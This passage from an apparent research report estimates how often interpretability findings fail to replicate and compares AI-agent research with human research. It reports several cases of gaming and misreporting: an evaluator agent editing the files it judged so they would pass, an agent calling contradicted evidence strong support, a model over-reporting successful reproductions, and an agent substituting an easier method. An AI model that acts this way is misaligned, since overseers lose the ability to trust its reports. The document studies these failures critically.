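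Researchers can check a finding by comparing it with what the same method yields on a random network. This takes little effort, and they could do it for many old findings at once. When Méloux and colleagues applied a formal version of this comparison to classifiers trained on a model's activity, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. But they call it "a very low bar", and a finding that passes may still be wrong about how the trained model works.

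### Two explanations of one network

The dispute about group multiplication better shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding has failed. It concerns small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two shuffles of five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network has to output.

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task and concluded instead that the network sorts shuffles into families called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to the third position, and computes the answer from these families. Lan and colleagues point out that the two papers contradicted each other, though both passed peer review and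 appeared credible.

Wu and colleagues reconciled the two explanations in 2025 with a single framework, which is now the current account. Each explanation was partly correct, and differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

In 2024, a tally of reversals could reasonably have counted the matrix explanation as reversed. A year later, both that explanation and the coset explanation, which had seemed to correct it, should have been labeled partly right. The networks were tiny, researchers could inspect every weight, and the task's right answers were all known. Claims about large language models are much harder to check, so the first reversals of those claims are probably no more reliable.

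### Why these cases give no failure rate

The table isn't enough to calculate a failure rate because it lists only the failures, not the total number of findings tested. Nine troubled claims would be 45% of 20 tested findings, but less than half a percent of 2,000. Nobody keeps a list of all the interpretability findings that other researchers have tested, and successful tests are less likely to lead to papers that people remember.

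Fame adds to this problem because other researchers have more reason to test a widely used claim and are probably more willing to publish the result. *Position* (2025), which calls for machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations, notes that reputable researchers have publicly contested several top papers, including a prize-winning paper from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on the privacy benefits of data condensation. Ordinary papers may not fail as often as those that attract this kind of scrutiny.

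Less famous findings might fail more often than famous ones. Lan and colleagues say that work by leading experts benefits from rigorous internal checks that the broader research community lacks. If so, famous findings could be more reliable than average and still make up most of the known reversals, because hardly anyone tests the rest.

Many tests also never appear in the literature. Lan and colleagues say that negative results and failed replications often end up in forum posts, chat servers or private messages, where few people see them and some disappear. Companies may also have tested findings privately. A commenter on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication group, suggested that AI companies effectively replicate a safety technique when they adopt it. The plan's author doubted that this happens much and pointed out that outsiders don't see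 the results anyway.

Another problem is that most rows in the table concern a method, while a speedup estimate counts findings. When a type of saliency map fails, it casts doubt on every explanation that relied on it, and no one knows how many there were. The last row concerns only one attention head, so a count that treats these two rows equally is not very meaningful.

### Sets with a known number of tests

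A better comparison set starts with a list of papers or claims and includes the outcome for each one. Edward Raff did this for machine learning in 2019, reporting on 255 papers he had tried to reproduce without using the original authors' code. He succeeded with 162 and failed with 93, a failure rate of 36%.

Raff's count is valuable because it includes the successes and because one person applied the same standard throughout. But it measures reproduction, and a paper whose claim is true may fail to reproduce because it left out a detail that the code depended on. A success means only that the reported numbers came out again. Raff had also chosen which papers to work on, most had nothing to do with interpretability, and they appeared between 1984 and 2017. The 36% failure rate could easily be too high or too low for last year's claims about attention heads.

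Second Look Research is closer in subject, since it replicates work in AI safety, including interpretability, and publishes the code. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which appears to be its founding plan, describes rebuilding each experiment from the paper's text and then looking for weaknesses. Beyond reproducing the result, the replicators ask whether it holds up statistically, whether it is specific to one model, and whether the original authors compared it with a proper baseline.

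The plan's author expected most replications to find that "everything works", with at most two very minor issues. The author argued that influential papers are rarely wrong in a straightforward way, and that their claims are usually true in some sense but leave out part of the story. The nine cases above fit that description fairly well. But the author was only making a prediction, and Second Look's account of its first summer describes individual results without giving an overall failure rate.

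Even a complete tally from the group would need careful handling. The plan lists five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper shapes discussion of AI safety
- how much other research depends on it
- whether it seems unlikely to replicate or generalize
- how difficult the replication would be
- how recent the paper is

The third criterion pushes the failure rate up because it favours papers that already look doubtful. The criteria make sense for a group that wants to be useful with a small budget, but its failure rate would describe only the papers it picked. Transparent Replications, which replicates recent papers from top psychology journals, selects them at random for this reason.

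### The ICML 2026 reproductions

The largest set by far comes from a public challenge in which people used AI coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML 2026. Hugging Face (2026) ran the challenge with the research platform alphaXiv from 15 July to 2 August. The agents recorded their experiments in public logbooks, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each claim.

The main figures here come from a third-party summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Hugging Face's report on the results. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

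The 23% understates the failure rate among papers with a clear result, because the denominator includes papers for which the agents never reached one. Missing materials and small-scale tests left many cases inconclusive. Since 51% of papers had a verified claim and 23% had a falsified or contested one, at least 26% had neither. Excluding those papers raises the share with a failure to between 31% and 45%, depending on how many papers had both kinds of claim.

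For a count of findings, the relevant failure rate is the rate per claim, which the published figures leave uncertain by a factor of five. The summary reports 35,908 extracted claims, or about five per logbook if a claim is counted again each time another logbook tested it. Suppose every paper had five claims and the agents tested all of them. The failure rate per claim would be a little under 5% if each troubled paper had one bad claim, and 23%, the same as the rate per paper, if all five claims in each failed.

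The scoring rules probably affected the results too. Hugging Face gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale reproduction, and nothing otherwise. Scoring both verdicts equally is sensible, because nobody gains by confirming a false claim. But inconclusive results earned nothing, so participants had a reason to reach a verdict and to choose papers where they could do so easily. There was also a $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result.

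Hugging Face told the agents in its guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to attempt a reproduction even when a paper had no released code. It also let them replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class, unless the commercial model was the paper's own contribution. In the terms used here, that moves the test some way from reproduction towards replication. A claim could then fail because it does not hold for the substitute model, which would make the claim narrower than it looked but not necessarily false.

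Independent attempts on the same paper often disagreed. According to a summary of Abid's report, 242 papers had conflicting results. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the challenge's runner-up, did a recount and found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that were marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Nobody seems to have checked the recount, though its number of papers is close to the official one.

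The commenter's example shows how this can happen without a coding error. A mathematical result was supposed to hold for a range of values up to and including two-thirds. One agent tested exactly two-thirds at 60 network widths and found that the result failed. Another tested four smaller values at three widths, saw a miss just below two-thirds, and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both the first agent's falsification and the second agent's verification, because each matched the evidence in that agent's logbook. The first test was clearly better, but a tally counts the two equally.

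The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how hard people look. In the same recount, the two leading entrants each submitted about 1,940 claims. The winner falsified 160 of them (8%), and ProCreations falsified 267 (14%). They worked on different sets of papers, so luck or choice in which papers they covered may explain part of the gap. But other entrants had verified 142 of the claims that ProCreations falsified.

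Some of the falsifications held up, including one of a flawed theorem about robustness and one of an evaluation that was distorted because it counted the filler symbols used to make texts equally long. Authors confirmed several of the problems and began corrections. Other falsifications were found wrong on review, so this set has the same difficulty as the group-multiplication dispute. The 23% is based on challenges at the end of a 19-day event, and some of them will not last.

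### The same conference with a different result

SAI Labs also used AI agents to test papers from ICML 2026, but only the 168 selected for oral presentation. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 of these had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92 papers, and more than 80% of the claims in eight.

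Of these papers, 63% fail if passing means reproducing at least three claims, and 91% fail if it means reproducing over four-fifths of them. The challenge's 23% comes from the same conference in the same year. The gap probably reflects different ways of counting failures rather than oral papers being nearly three times as bad as the rest. The challenge counted claims that somebody had found evidence against, while SAI counted claims that its agents failed to confirm. A paper with missing data would count as a failure for SAI and as inconclusive in the challenge.

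*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, has the best sampling of any of these projects. They drew 100 empirical papers at random from another large conference and had an AI system compare each paper with its code. The system could retrieve code for 87 papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, 388 of medium or high severity. It found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% incorrect or trivial.

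The audit carefully measured discrepancies, most of which were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. A paper can have seven of these, the median number, and still be right in its main claim, so 92% is not a reasonable failure rate for findings. The audit does show that the evidence for many papers is too incomplete to check fully, which helps explain why so many attempts at reproduction end without a result.

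### Estimating a rate from a small sample

None of these sets measures how often interpretability findings fail. To estimate that rate, a laboratory could pick 20 of its older findings at random and have others try to replicate them. If six failed, the simple estimate would be 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. But 20 tests are few, so a method that shows the uncertainty and can take in outside evidence would be useful.

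The beta-binomial model does both. It describes what one believes about the failure rate before the tests with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. One can think of them roughly as *a* failures and *b* successes seen earlier. After *f* failures in *n* tests, the new curve is a beta distribution with *a* + *f* and *b* + *n* − *f*, and its mean is

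estimated failure rate = (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives a flat curve, called a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally plausible at the start. With six failures in 20 tests, the estimate is (1 + 6) ÷ (1 + 1 + 20) = 7/22, or about 32%. The middle 95% of the updated curve runs from 15% to 52%. Ten times as many tests with the same share of failures would narrow this range to roughly 24% to 37%.

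The calculation assumes that the findings were a random sample and that each fails independently of the others. The second assumption is doubtful for interpretability, where one flawed method can invalidate many findings at once. Suppose that the 20 findings come from four methods, five from each, and that the correlation between the outcomes of two findings from the same method is 0.5. The 20 tests would then carry about as much information as seven independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey sampling, and the true range would be much wider than 15% to 52%. Spreading the tests over more methods would narrow the range more than testing further findings from the same four.

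The laboratory can include outside evidence through its choice of *a* and *b*. If it thinks Raff's papers resemble its own findings, it can start from a failure rate near his 36% instead of a flat curve. It should not simply add his 93 failures and 162 successes to its own results, because those 255 loosely related papers would far outweigh the 20 tests of its own findings. The ICML challenge, with over 2,000 papers, would outweigh them even more.

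One way to limit this is to count the comparison set as a fixed number of imaginary tests. The table below uses 20, which gives the comparison set the same weight as the laboratory's own evidence. The rates are rounded to whole tests. The last column recalculates the earlier example, which had a raw speedup of 3 and a survival rate of 40% among the new findings, by replacing the baseline survival rate of 60% with the rate implied by each estimate. The six failures, the weight of 20 and the last column are invented for illustration.

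| Starting point | Failures assumed in 20 imaginary tests | Estimated failure rate | 95% range | Corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | none (*a* = *b* = 1) | 32% | 15% to 52% | 1.8 |
| ICML challenge, low estimate per claim | 1 | 17.5% | 8% to 31% | 1.5 |
| ICML challenge, per paper | 5 | 27.5% | 15% to 42% | 1.7 |
| Raff | 7 | 32.5% | 19% to 48% | 1.8 |
| SAI Labs, fewer than three claims reproduced | 13 | 47.5% | 32% to 63% | 2.3 |

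The estimated failure rate ranges from 17.5% to 47.5%, although the laboratory's own tests are the same in every row. Two of the rows come from a single event and differ only in whether they count papers or claims. Each 95% range is calculated as if its comparison set were the right one, so it does not reflect this disagreement. The range for the lowest estimate ends at 31% and the range for the highest begins at 32%, so the two do not overlap.

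A higher failure rate among the old findings also makes the speedup look larger, because the same 24 sound new findings are compared with fewer sound old ones. Someone who wants to report a large speedup therefore has a reason to choose the set of past findings with the highest failure rate. Applying the same historical rate to both cohorts would give the raw speedup of 3.

Of the sets available now, Raff's is probably the most reasonable baseline of human work to start from. He tested the papers himself over a long period, whereas the ICML verdicts are new and still changing. His set should carry less weight than 20 imaginary tests because it has so little to do with interpretability, though the weight makes almost no difference in this example because his failure rate is so close to the laboratory's. If the laboratory had found one failure in 20 instead of six, the uniform prior would give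 a failure rate of 9%, and Raff's set with a weight of 20 would give 20%. With a disagreement that large, replicating more of the laboratory's own findings would help far more than a better argument about which comparison set to use.

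## How often AI-produced interpretability work fails the checks made so far

Calculating the survival ratio also requires a survival rate for the new, AI-assisted findings, and there is less evidence for this rate than for that of the old ones. Nobody has taken a random sample of AI-produced interpretability findings and replicated them. Several groups have instead checked such work by rerunning its code, comparing it with published answers, or asking people who know the question well to review it. The failure rates they found range from 4% to 100%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

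### Thirty projects and a checklist

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates an interpretability project by running its code as well as reading its report. MechEvalAgent evaluated 30 projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, a research agent tried to rediscover known mechanisms, such as the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. In the second, the research agent worked on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or handles misspelled words. The third group consisted of research projects done by people, all with public code.

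MechEvalAgent checks a list of yes-or-no items under three headings. The coherence items include whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the authors justify those conclusions, and whether the report gives error bars or another measure of uncertainty. The reproducibility items cover whether the code runs and whether a second agent, which has not seen the report, gets the same results. The generalizability items cover whether the finding also holds in at least one example with a new model or new data.

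Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. One failed item is enough to put a project in either group, so these percentages are not failure rates for findings. There are up to eleven reproducibility items, and a project fails an item if it fails in any of three runs of the evaluator. If every project had an 80% chance of passing each of eleven items, independently of the others, 91% of projects would fail at least one. Some items also have little to do with whether a finding is true. One penalizes repeated code, and human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdict on it in only 30% to 40% of cases.

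One project looks like a false finding. The research agent claimed to have found the Mary-and-John circuit. A standard test is to run the circuit by itself and measure how much of the full model's preference for the right name it keeps. A good circuit keeps most of it. This one kept −4.2%, so on average it slightly favored the wrong name, but the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorized earlier work on this circuit. If so, its conclusion may resemble a true one even though its own evidence contradicts it.

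The five consistency items failed 27.3% of the time on average, according to the published figures. Four of them failed at rates of 80% (measures of uncertainty), 23.3% (following the plan), 23.3% (justification) and 6.7% (size of the effect), which leaves about 3.3% for the fifth, whether the conclusions match the recorded results. That is one project in 30, and it must be the −4.2% circuit, which failed this item.

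Matching the recorded results is a low standard, though. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for unanswerable questions, even though disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. MechEvalAgent flagged this claim as poorly justified. Seven projects failed the justification item, and that count is probably a better guide to how many made unsupported claims, although the item also covers unexplained design choices.

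### Code that fails to run

Most of the reproducibility failures were execution errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. These errors prevent other people from checking a finding, but they don't show that it is wrong. The original researchers may well have run the same code successfully. In one human project, a notebook would not open because its file lacked a closing bracket. In another, the paper reported tests of robustness to attacks, but the authors had not released the code for them. Both projects failed without anyone learning whether the results were right.

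Agents' projects also lost marks for errors the agents had already fixed. An agent would often get an array shape wrong, inspect the array and correct the mistake in the next block of code.

Code that runs but gives a different result is a more serious problem, but even that does not always count against the claim. A research agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The difference exceeded the 5% tolerance, so the project failed, although the higher correlation supports the claim better. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it, which is sloppy but did not make the claim false.

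A project with a repository in perfect order could also pass the checklist with its main interpretation wrong. The human group includes the work by Meng and colleagues on locating facts, which Hase and colleagues later reinterpreted using a kind of test that the checklist doesn't include.

A laboratory that uses such a tool should therefore record a crash as a missing test, especially if the older findings never went through the same tool.

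### The split between people and agents

The average pass rate per item was 78.9% for the human projects, 75.0% for the agent's attempts to rediscover known mechanisms and 75.7% for its work on open questions. The average of the agent's two rates is 0.96 times the human rate, so the two hardly differ on this measure. The comparison is slightly uneven because the items on following instructions did not apply to the human projects.

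The results are very different for the item on measures of uncertainty, which all 20 agent projects and four of the ten human projects failed. Those 24 projects, 80% of the total, are the only ones with a coherence failure. So 60% of the human projects and none of the agent projects were free of coherence failures, which makes the ratio of the agent share to the human share zero.

So a single study can support a ratio of 0.96 or 0, and neither is a survival ratio. Leaving out error bars doesn't make a claim false, but it makes it harder to tell whether the result was luck. This fault is also unusually easy to fix, since a team could instruct its agents to include error bars. All the generalizability failures, however, were in human projects, partly because people often write demonstration code for one type of model.

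Another difference between the groups is that the human projects include some of the best-known work in the field, which people had presumably polished before release, while the agent's projects appear to be its unfiltered output. In practice, a team would discard some of it.

MechEvalAgent's verdicts are fairly good. It caught 67 of the 87 problems human experts found, plus 51 they missed. But only one expert, who was also an author of the study, reviewed each project. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, but stricter prompts nearly stopped this.

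### Answers from memory

Comparing an agent's answers with published ones seems to avoid the problem of broken code. Haklay and colleagues did this for the circuit-studying agent described earlier, using six circuits that people had already explained. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge, matching each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The descriptions often matched, but the agent did no better than a one-shot version, in which Claude wrote its description in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

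The agreement may overstate how well the agent would do on a new circuit. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so a reader of the results would probably not have noticed that it knew the circuit. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one, though it did not recall the paper.

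To see how much memory contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed each real experimental result with a randomly rearranged version and increased the random share in steps. Performance barely changed at first, then dropped substantially once the random share passed 70%. Memory therefore can't fully explain the performance, since a system that ignored the experiments would have been unaffected. Before the drop, Claude could have been remembering the answer or finding the pattern through the noise.

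Errors in the human answers distort the comparison in the other direction. Besides the doubtful label on head 2.6, the researchers found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that did not consistently behave as the original paper described. An agent that describes such a head correctly is marked wrong.

Haklay and colleagues therefore also tried a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. They scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five tasks they tested, random groupings scored −0.24, the agent's −0.01 and the human experts' 0.13, which puts the agent about 63% of the way from chance to the experts. This comparison is fairer because the agent's and the experts' groupings are scored the same way, but it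 only tests which heads belong together, not whether the description of what each group does is correct.

### Nineteen of fifty feature labels

The best evidence on feature labels is a small manual check that Parkhamchuk and Payne did in a project for the SPAR research programme. They reviewed explanations for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, a small open Google model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the explanations through Delphi, a widely used labelling tool. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one of five criteria for correctness and readability. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 52%, and all the features came from one layer of one model.

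| Problem | Explanations | Would it count as a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Factually wrong | 2 | Yes |
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Depends on how far off |
| Describes the input when the feature mainly affects the next word | 7 | Depends on what the label claims |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | No |

One of the wrong explanations was that a feature detects "short substrings", when it actually responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong ones was 89 words long, and a person could have described the same thing in 14. The failure rate is between 4% and 32%, depending on how many of the 14 intermediate cases count as failures.

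Parkhamchuk and Payne did not report a comparable failure rate for human labels. They compared people and AI on an automatic score, which measures how well another model can use an explanation to predict when a feature will activate. On 27 features, Delphi averaged 83.8%, an agent with extra experimental tools 81.6%, and human interpretability researchers 67.6%.

Taken at face value, this would put the survival ratio for Delphi's labels at 1.24, but the score seems to penalize careful explanations. For one feature, Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", and scored 97.5% on predicting which sentences activate the feature. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", which activate the feature too, and scored 59%. The researchers think the extra detail causes the scoring model to make mistakes. They also found that a simple script could outscore both Delphi and the agent by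 trying several styles of explanation and keeping whichever scored highest.

The manual check is more convincing than the automatic score, but it is also biased, because the human explanations were written to satisfy the same five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne used to judge the automated ones.

### Good procedure and rejected papers

More specialized agents seem to carry out experiments quite well. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested their research agent of the same name on 16 recent interpretability papers. The agent received only each paper's claim, not the paper or its code, and had to design and run its own test, so this was closer to replication than to reproduction. Three human experts scored each attempt on its use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist averaged 83% to 92% on these four dimensions, roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's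 general coding agent, and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist, another autonomous research system.

These scores rate the method used, so they do not mean that 83% to 92% of the claims held up. An attempt could contradict the paper and still score well if it included a plausible explanation for the difference. The developers ran the comparison themselves, so an outside check would be useful.

The gap between the systems matters more for the survival rate. AI Scientist did badly mainly because it used up its budget dealing with missing software and unfamiliar data formats. Claude Code coped better but sometimes replaced the method a claim required with an easier one. A laboratory that changes its agent may therefore change its survival rate, even if its researchers and standards stay the same. Scores also varied by subject. On safety, Mechanist averaged only 67% and Claude Code 48%, but these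 averages rest on very few papers, since the 16 papers were spread over nine topics.

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a claim to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. One paper was about the structure and control of a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

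The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but they had difficulty judging what the experiments had shown. Both started with reasonable hypotheses, then dropped them after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. In the study on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found no advantage, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automated review had made the same objection, that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out an advantage. The agent responded to this kind of criticism by adding caveats.

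The two rejections don't show that both findings are false. A narrower version of the claim about tables, that these particular signals gave no advantage, may well be true. Reviewers also reject papers for being dull or hard to read, and both of these papers were apparently very hard to read. Such faults affect the average weight of a finding more than its chance of being true. It is also encouraging that the researchers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and that in the persona study the agent ran a test that overturned its own main claim.

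The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had nearly all the same problems, so the problems are probably not specific to one model. A count of findings might not include papers like these, because a competent supervisor would have stopped them. But if a laboratory publishes its agents' conclusions without much review, overbroad negative results are a likely failure.

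### A range for the survival ratio

Only a few of these checks compare AI-produced work with human work at all, and their ratios are far apart.

| Measure | AI-produced | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with no coherence failure (Bai and colleagues) | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| Quality of component groups above chance (Haklay and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Checklist items passed (Bai and colleagues) | 75% | 79% | 0.96 |
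| Automatic score for feature labels (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | 84% | 68% | 1.24 |

The first row depends entirely on error bars and the last on a score that penalizes careful work, so neither should carry much weight. The justification item in the study by Bai and colleagues gives another estimate. Seven of the 30 projects failed it, but the published averages do not show how many of those were the agent's. If all seven were, 65% of the agent's projects passed, compared with 100% of the human ones, a ratio of 0.65. The ratio would be higher if some of the failures were human projects.

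For AI-assisted findings that a person reviewed before publication, a survival ratio of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable. This range is a judgement based on indirect evidence, not a 95% interval.

The upper end assumes that the near-equal checklist scores are a fair guide and that people discard the worst of what agents produce. The human projects in that comparison were probably better than average, which also suggests the true ratio could be close to 1. The lower end is below the two values near 0.65 because agents have mostly been tested on familiar questions. Claude had memorized one of the circuits, and the open-ended studies went badly.

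The ratio could still fall outside this range. A team that uses AI mainly to check its claims might do better than it did before, with a ratio above 1. The ratio could be well below 0.5 for agents that choose their own hypotheses and publish without review.

With a raw speedup of 3, the range gives a corrected speedup of 1.5 to 3. The break-even ratio is one-third, so these checks don't suggest that the speedup has disappeared, but they leave its size uncertain by a factor of two.

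### Updating on a quick check

A laboratory can narrow the range by testing its own findings, and the cheapest way to start is with a quick check. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of a certain kind of finding are sound, and that a check passes 90% of sound findings and 50% of unsound ones. Out of 100 findings, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54 | 6 | 60 |
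| Unsound | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Of the 74 findings that pass, 54 are sound, so a pass raises the probability that a finding is sound from 60% to 73%. Of the 26 that fail, six are sound, so a failure lowers it to 23%. A failure changes the estimate more because sound findings rarely fail this check, while unsound ones pass half the time.

Passing a second check with the same error rates would raise a finding's chance of being correct to 83%, but only if the two checks' errors are independent.

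The share of findings that pass is not the survival rate. In the example, 74% pass although only 60% are sound. With these error rates, one can work backwards:

survival rate = (share that pass − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5).

If 42 of 60 new findings pass, the share is 70% and the estimated survival rate is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 50%. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies the sampling error, so the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 79%, even though the laboratory has checked all 60 findings. Because half of the unsound findings pass, the check is a poor way to measure a survival rate, though it is useful for deciding which findings to examine first.

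This check can still be worth running before publication. In the earlier worked example, 24 of 60 new findings were sound, and the baseline cohort had 12 sound findings and eight false ones. If the team published only the new findings that passed, it would keep about 22 sound ones and 18 of the 36 false ones. The corrected speedup would fall from 2 to 1.8. But if each false finding does half as much harm as a sound one does good, the speedup after subtracting that harm would rise from 0.75 to about 1.6.

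All of this depends on knowing how often the check is wrong. The laboratory can estimate that by running the check on older findings that have already been confirmed or refuted, ideally ones the agent has not memorized. It should repeat this whenever the check changes, because small design changes can matter a lot. When Bai and colleagues removed MechEvalAgent's access to the code, or its ability to run it, agreement with the human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

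### When an agent cannot reproduce a result

A failed reproduction by an agent is usually weaker evidence against a result than a failed quick check, because agents often fail to reproduce sound results.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, agents had to reproduce one number from whichever experiment supporting the main claim needed the least computing, and they were given enough computing time to do it. The best agent reproduced 14 of 34 results (41%) where the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 15% where no code was available.

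This is much less favourable than the results on CORE-Bench, because that benchmark excludes papers whose results do not reproduce from the released code. None of the four agents in RECLAIM was from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and stronger agents would presumably do better.

In most of the failed runs, the agent did not test the claim properly. Of the 299 failures that the researchers could classify, the agent followed the method and got a different number in only 76. In the rest, it made a mistake such as running the wrong experiment, measuring the wrong model, or rebuilding the method without checking any part of it against the paper. Failed runs used 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most did not fail for lack of computing power. Even the 76 are hard to interpret, because random variation or different hardware might explain the different numbers, and nobody tried to reproduce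 the same papers by hand.

Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of being sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of sound findings and no unsound ones. If the agent fails to reproduce the finding, the chance drops only to 47%. If the reproduction rate for sound findings is 15%, the figure without released code, the chance drops to 56%. False findings can reproduce too, so assuming that none do overstates how much a failure lowers the chance. However, 41% may be too low a rate for sound results, because some of the 34 numbers might be impossible for anyone to reproduce. If a fifth of them were, the agent would have reproduced about half of the others, and a failure would lower the chance to 42%. All of these chances are well above the 23% that remains after a failed quick check.

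Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the four models tested, reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor, another AI model, confirmed only ten of its runs. The strongest agent undercounted, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Putting people in charge helps, but there is less evidence that giving them AI tools does. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned teams of researchers to reproduce social science papers with or without AI help. Teams with AI help succeeded about as often as teams without it, and teams that left most of the work to the AI did much worse. The study used versions of ChatGPT that are much less capable than current agents, so the result may not hold today. It is still a reason not to assume that a team's checks have become more accurate just because the team now uses AI.

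A laboratory can learn more from failed reproductions by first asking the agent to reproduce a simpler result from the same paper. In RECLAIM, the agents that rebuilt a method tended to check the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before starting the expensive run. If an agent reproduces the simpler result but not the main one, the failure deserves a closer look. If it can't reproduce the simpler result, the finding should still count as untested.

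## Estimating reversals that have not yet been reported

Reversals published by other researchers, like a laboratory's own checks, are evidence about its recent findings, but most reversals for a recent cohort have not been published yet. Epidemiologists face the same delay in reports of deaths, and insurers in reports of claims, and both have methods for estimating how many reports are still to come. These methods give the right failure rate for research findings only if other researchers eventually test nearly all of them, which is doubtful in interpretability.

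### Deaths that took two weeks to count

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity whose data arrive late. In the spring of 2020, the Swedish Public Health Agency published a daily chart of COVID-19 deaths by date of death. Many reports took more than ten days to arrive, so the bars for the latest days were always too short, and the epidemic seemed to be receding whether or not it was. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, call this an "illusion of a downward trend". At the peak, deaths seemed to be levelling off at around 60 a day. More than two weeks later, when all the reports were in, the figure was close to 120. The agency knew about the delay and ended its trend line ten days before the latest date, but it left the short bars on the chart.

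Older dates show what share of deaths is usually reported after a given delay, and that share can be used to correct recent counts. If hospitals normally report 3% of deaths on the day they occur, four same-day reports suggest about 133 deaths. Altmejd and colleagues adapted their version of this correction from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by trapping and removing animals day after day. The daily catch shrinks as fewer animals remain, and how fast it shrinks indicates how many are left. New reports of deaths on a given date dwindle in the same way as fewer remain unreported.

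In interpretability, publishing a finding corresponds to a death in an epidemic, and reversing the finding corresponds to the late report of that death. Just as missing death reports make an epidemic look milder, missing reversals make recent research look sounder, which favours the newer, AI-assisted findings.

### A triangle of reversals

Epidemiologists and insurers arrange such data in a reporting triangle, with one row per cohort and one column per stage of delay. This example uses invented numbers to show what a laboratory would know at the end of 2025. Year 1 is the year of publication.

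| Cohort | Findings | Reversals by end of year 1 | By end of year 2 | By end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 2024 | 50 | 5 | 13 | |
| 2025 | 100 | 12 | | |

The triangle's empty cells fall on future dates. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott et al., 2023) describes nowcasting as filling in these cells so that the triangle becomes a square. The data are right-truncated, meaning that they include a reversal only if its delay is shorter than the time since publication.

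The cohorts have similar reversal rates at the same age. By the end of year 1, researchers had reversed 10% of the 2023 findings, 10% of the 2024 findings and 12% of the 2025 findings. Dividing the latest count in each row by the number of findings gives rates of 30%, 26% and 12%, which make the work appear to have become much more reliable because the older findings have had longer to be reversed.

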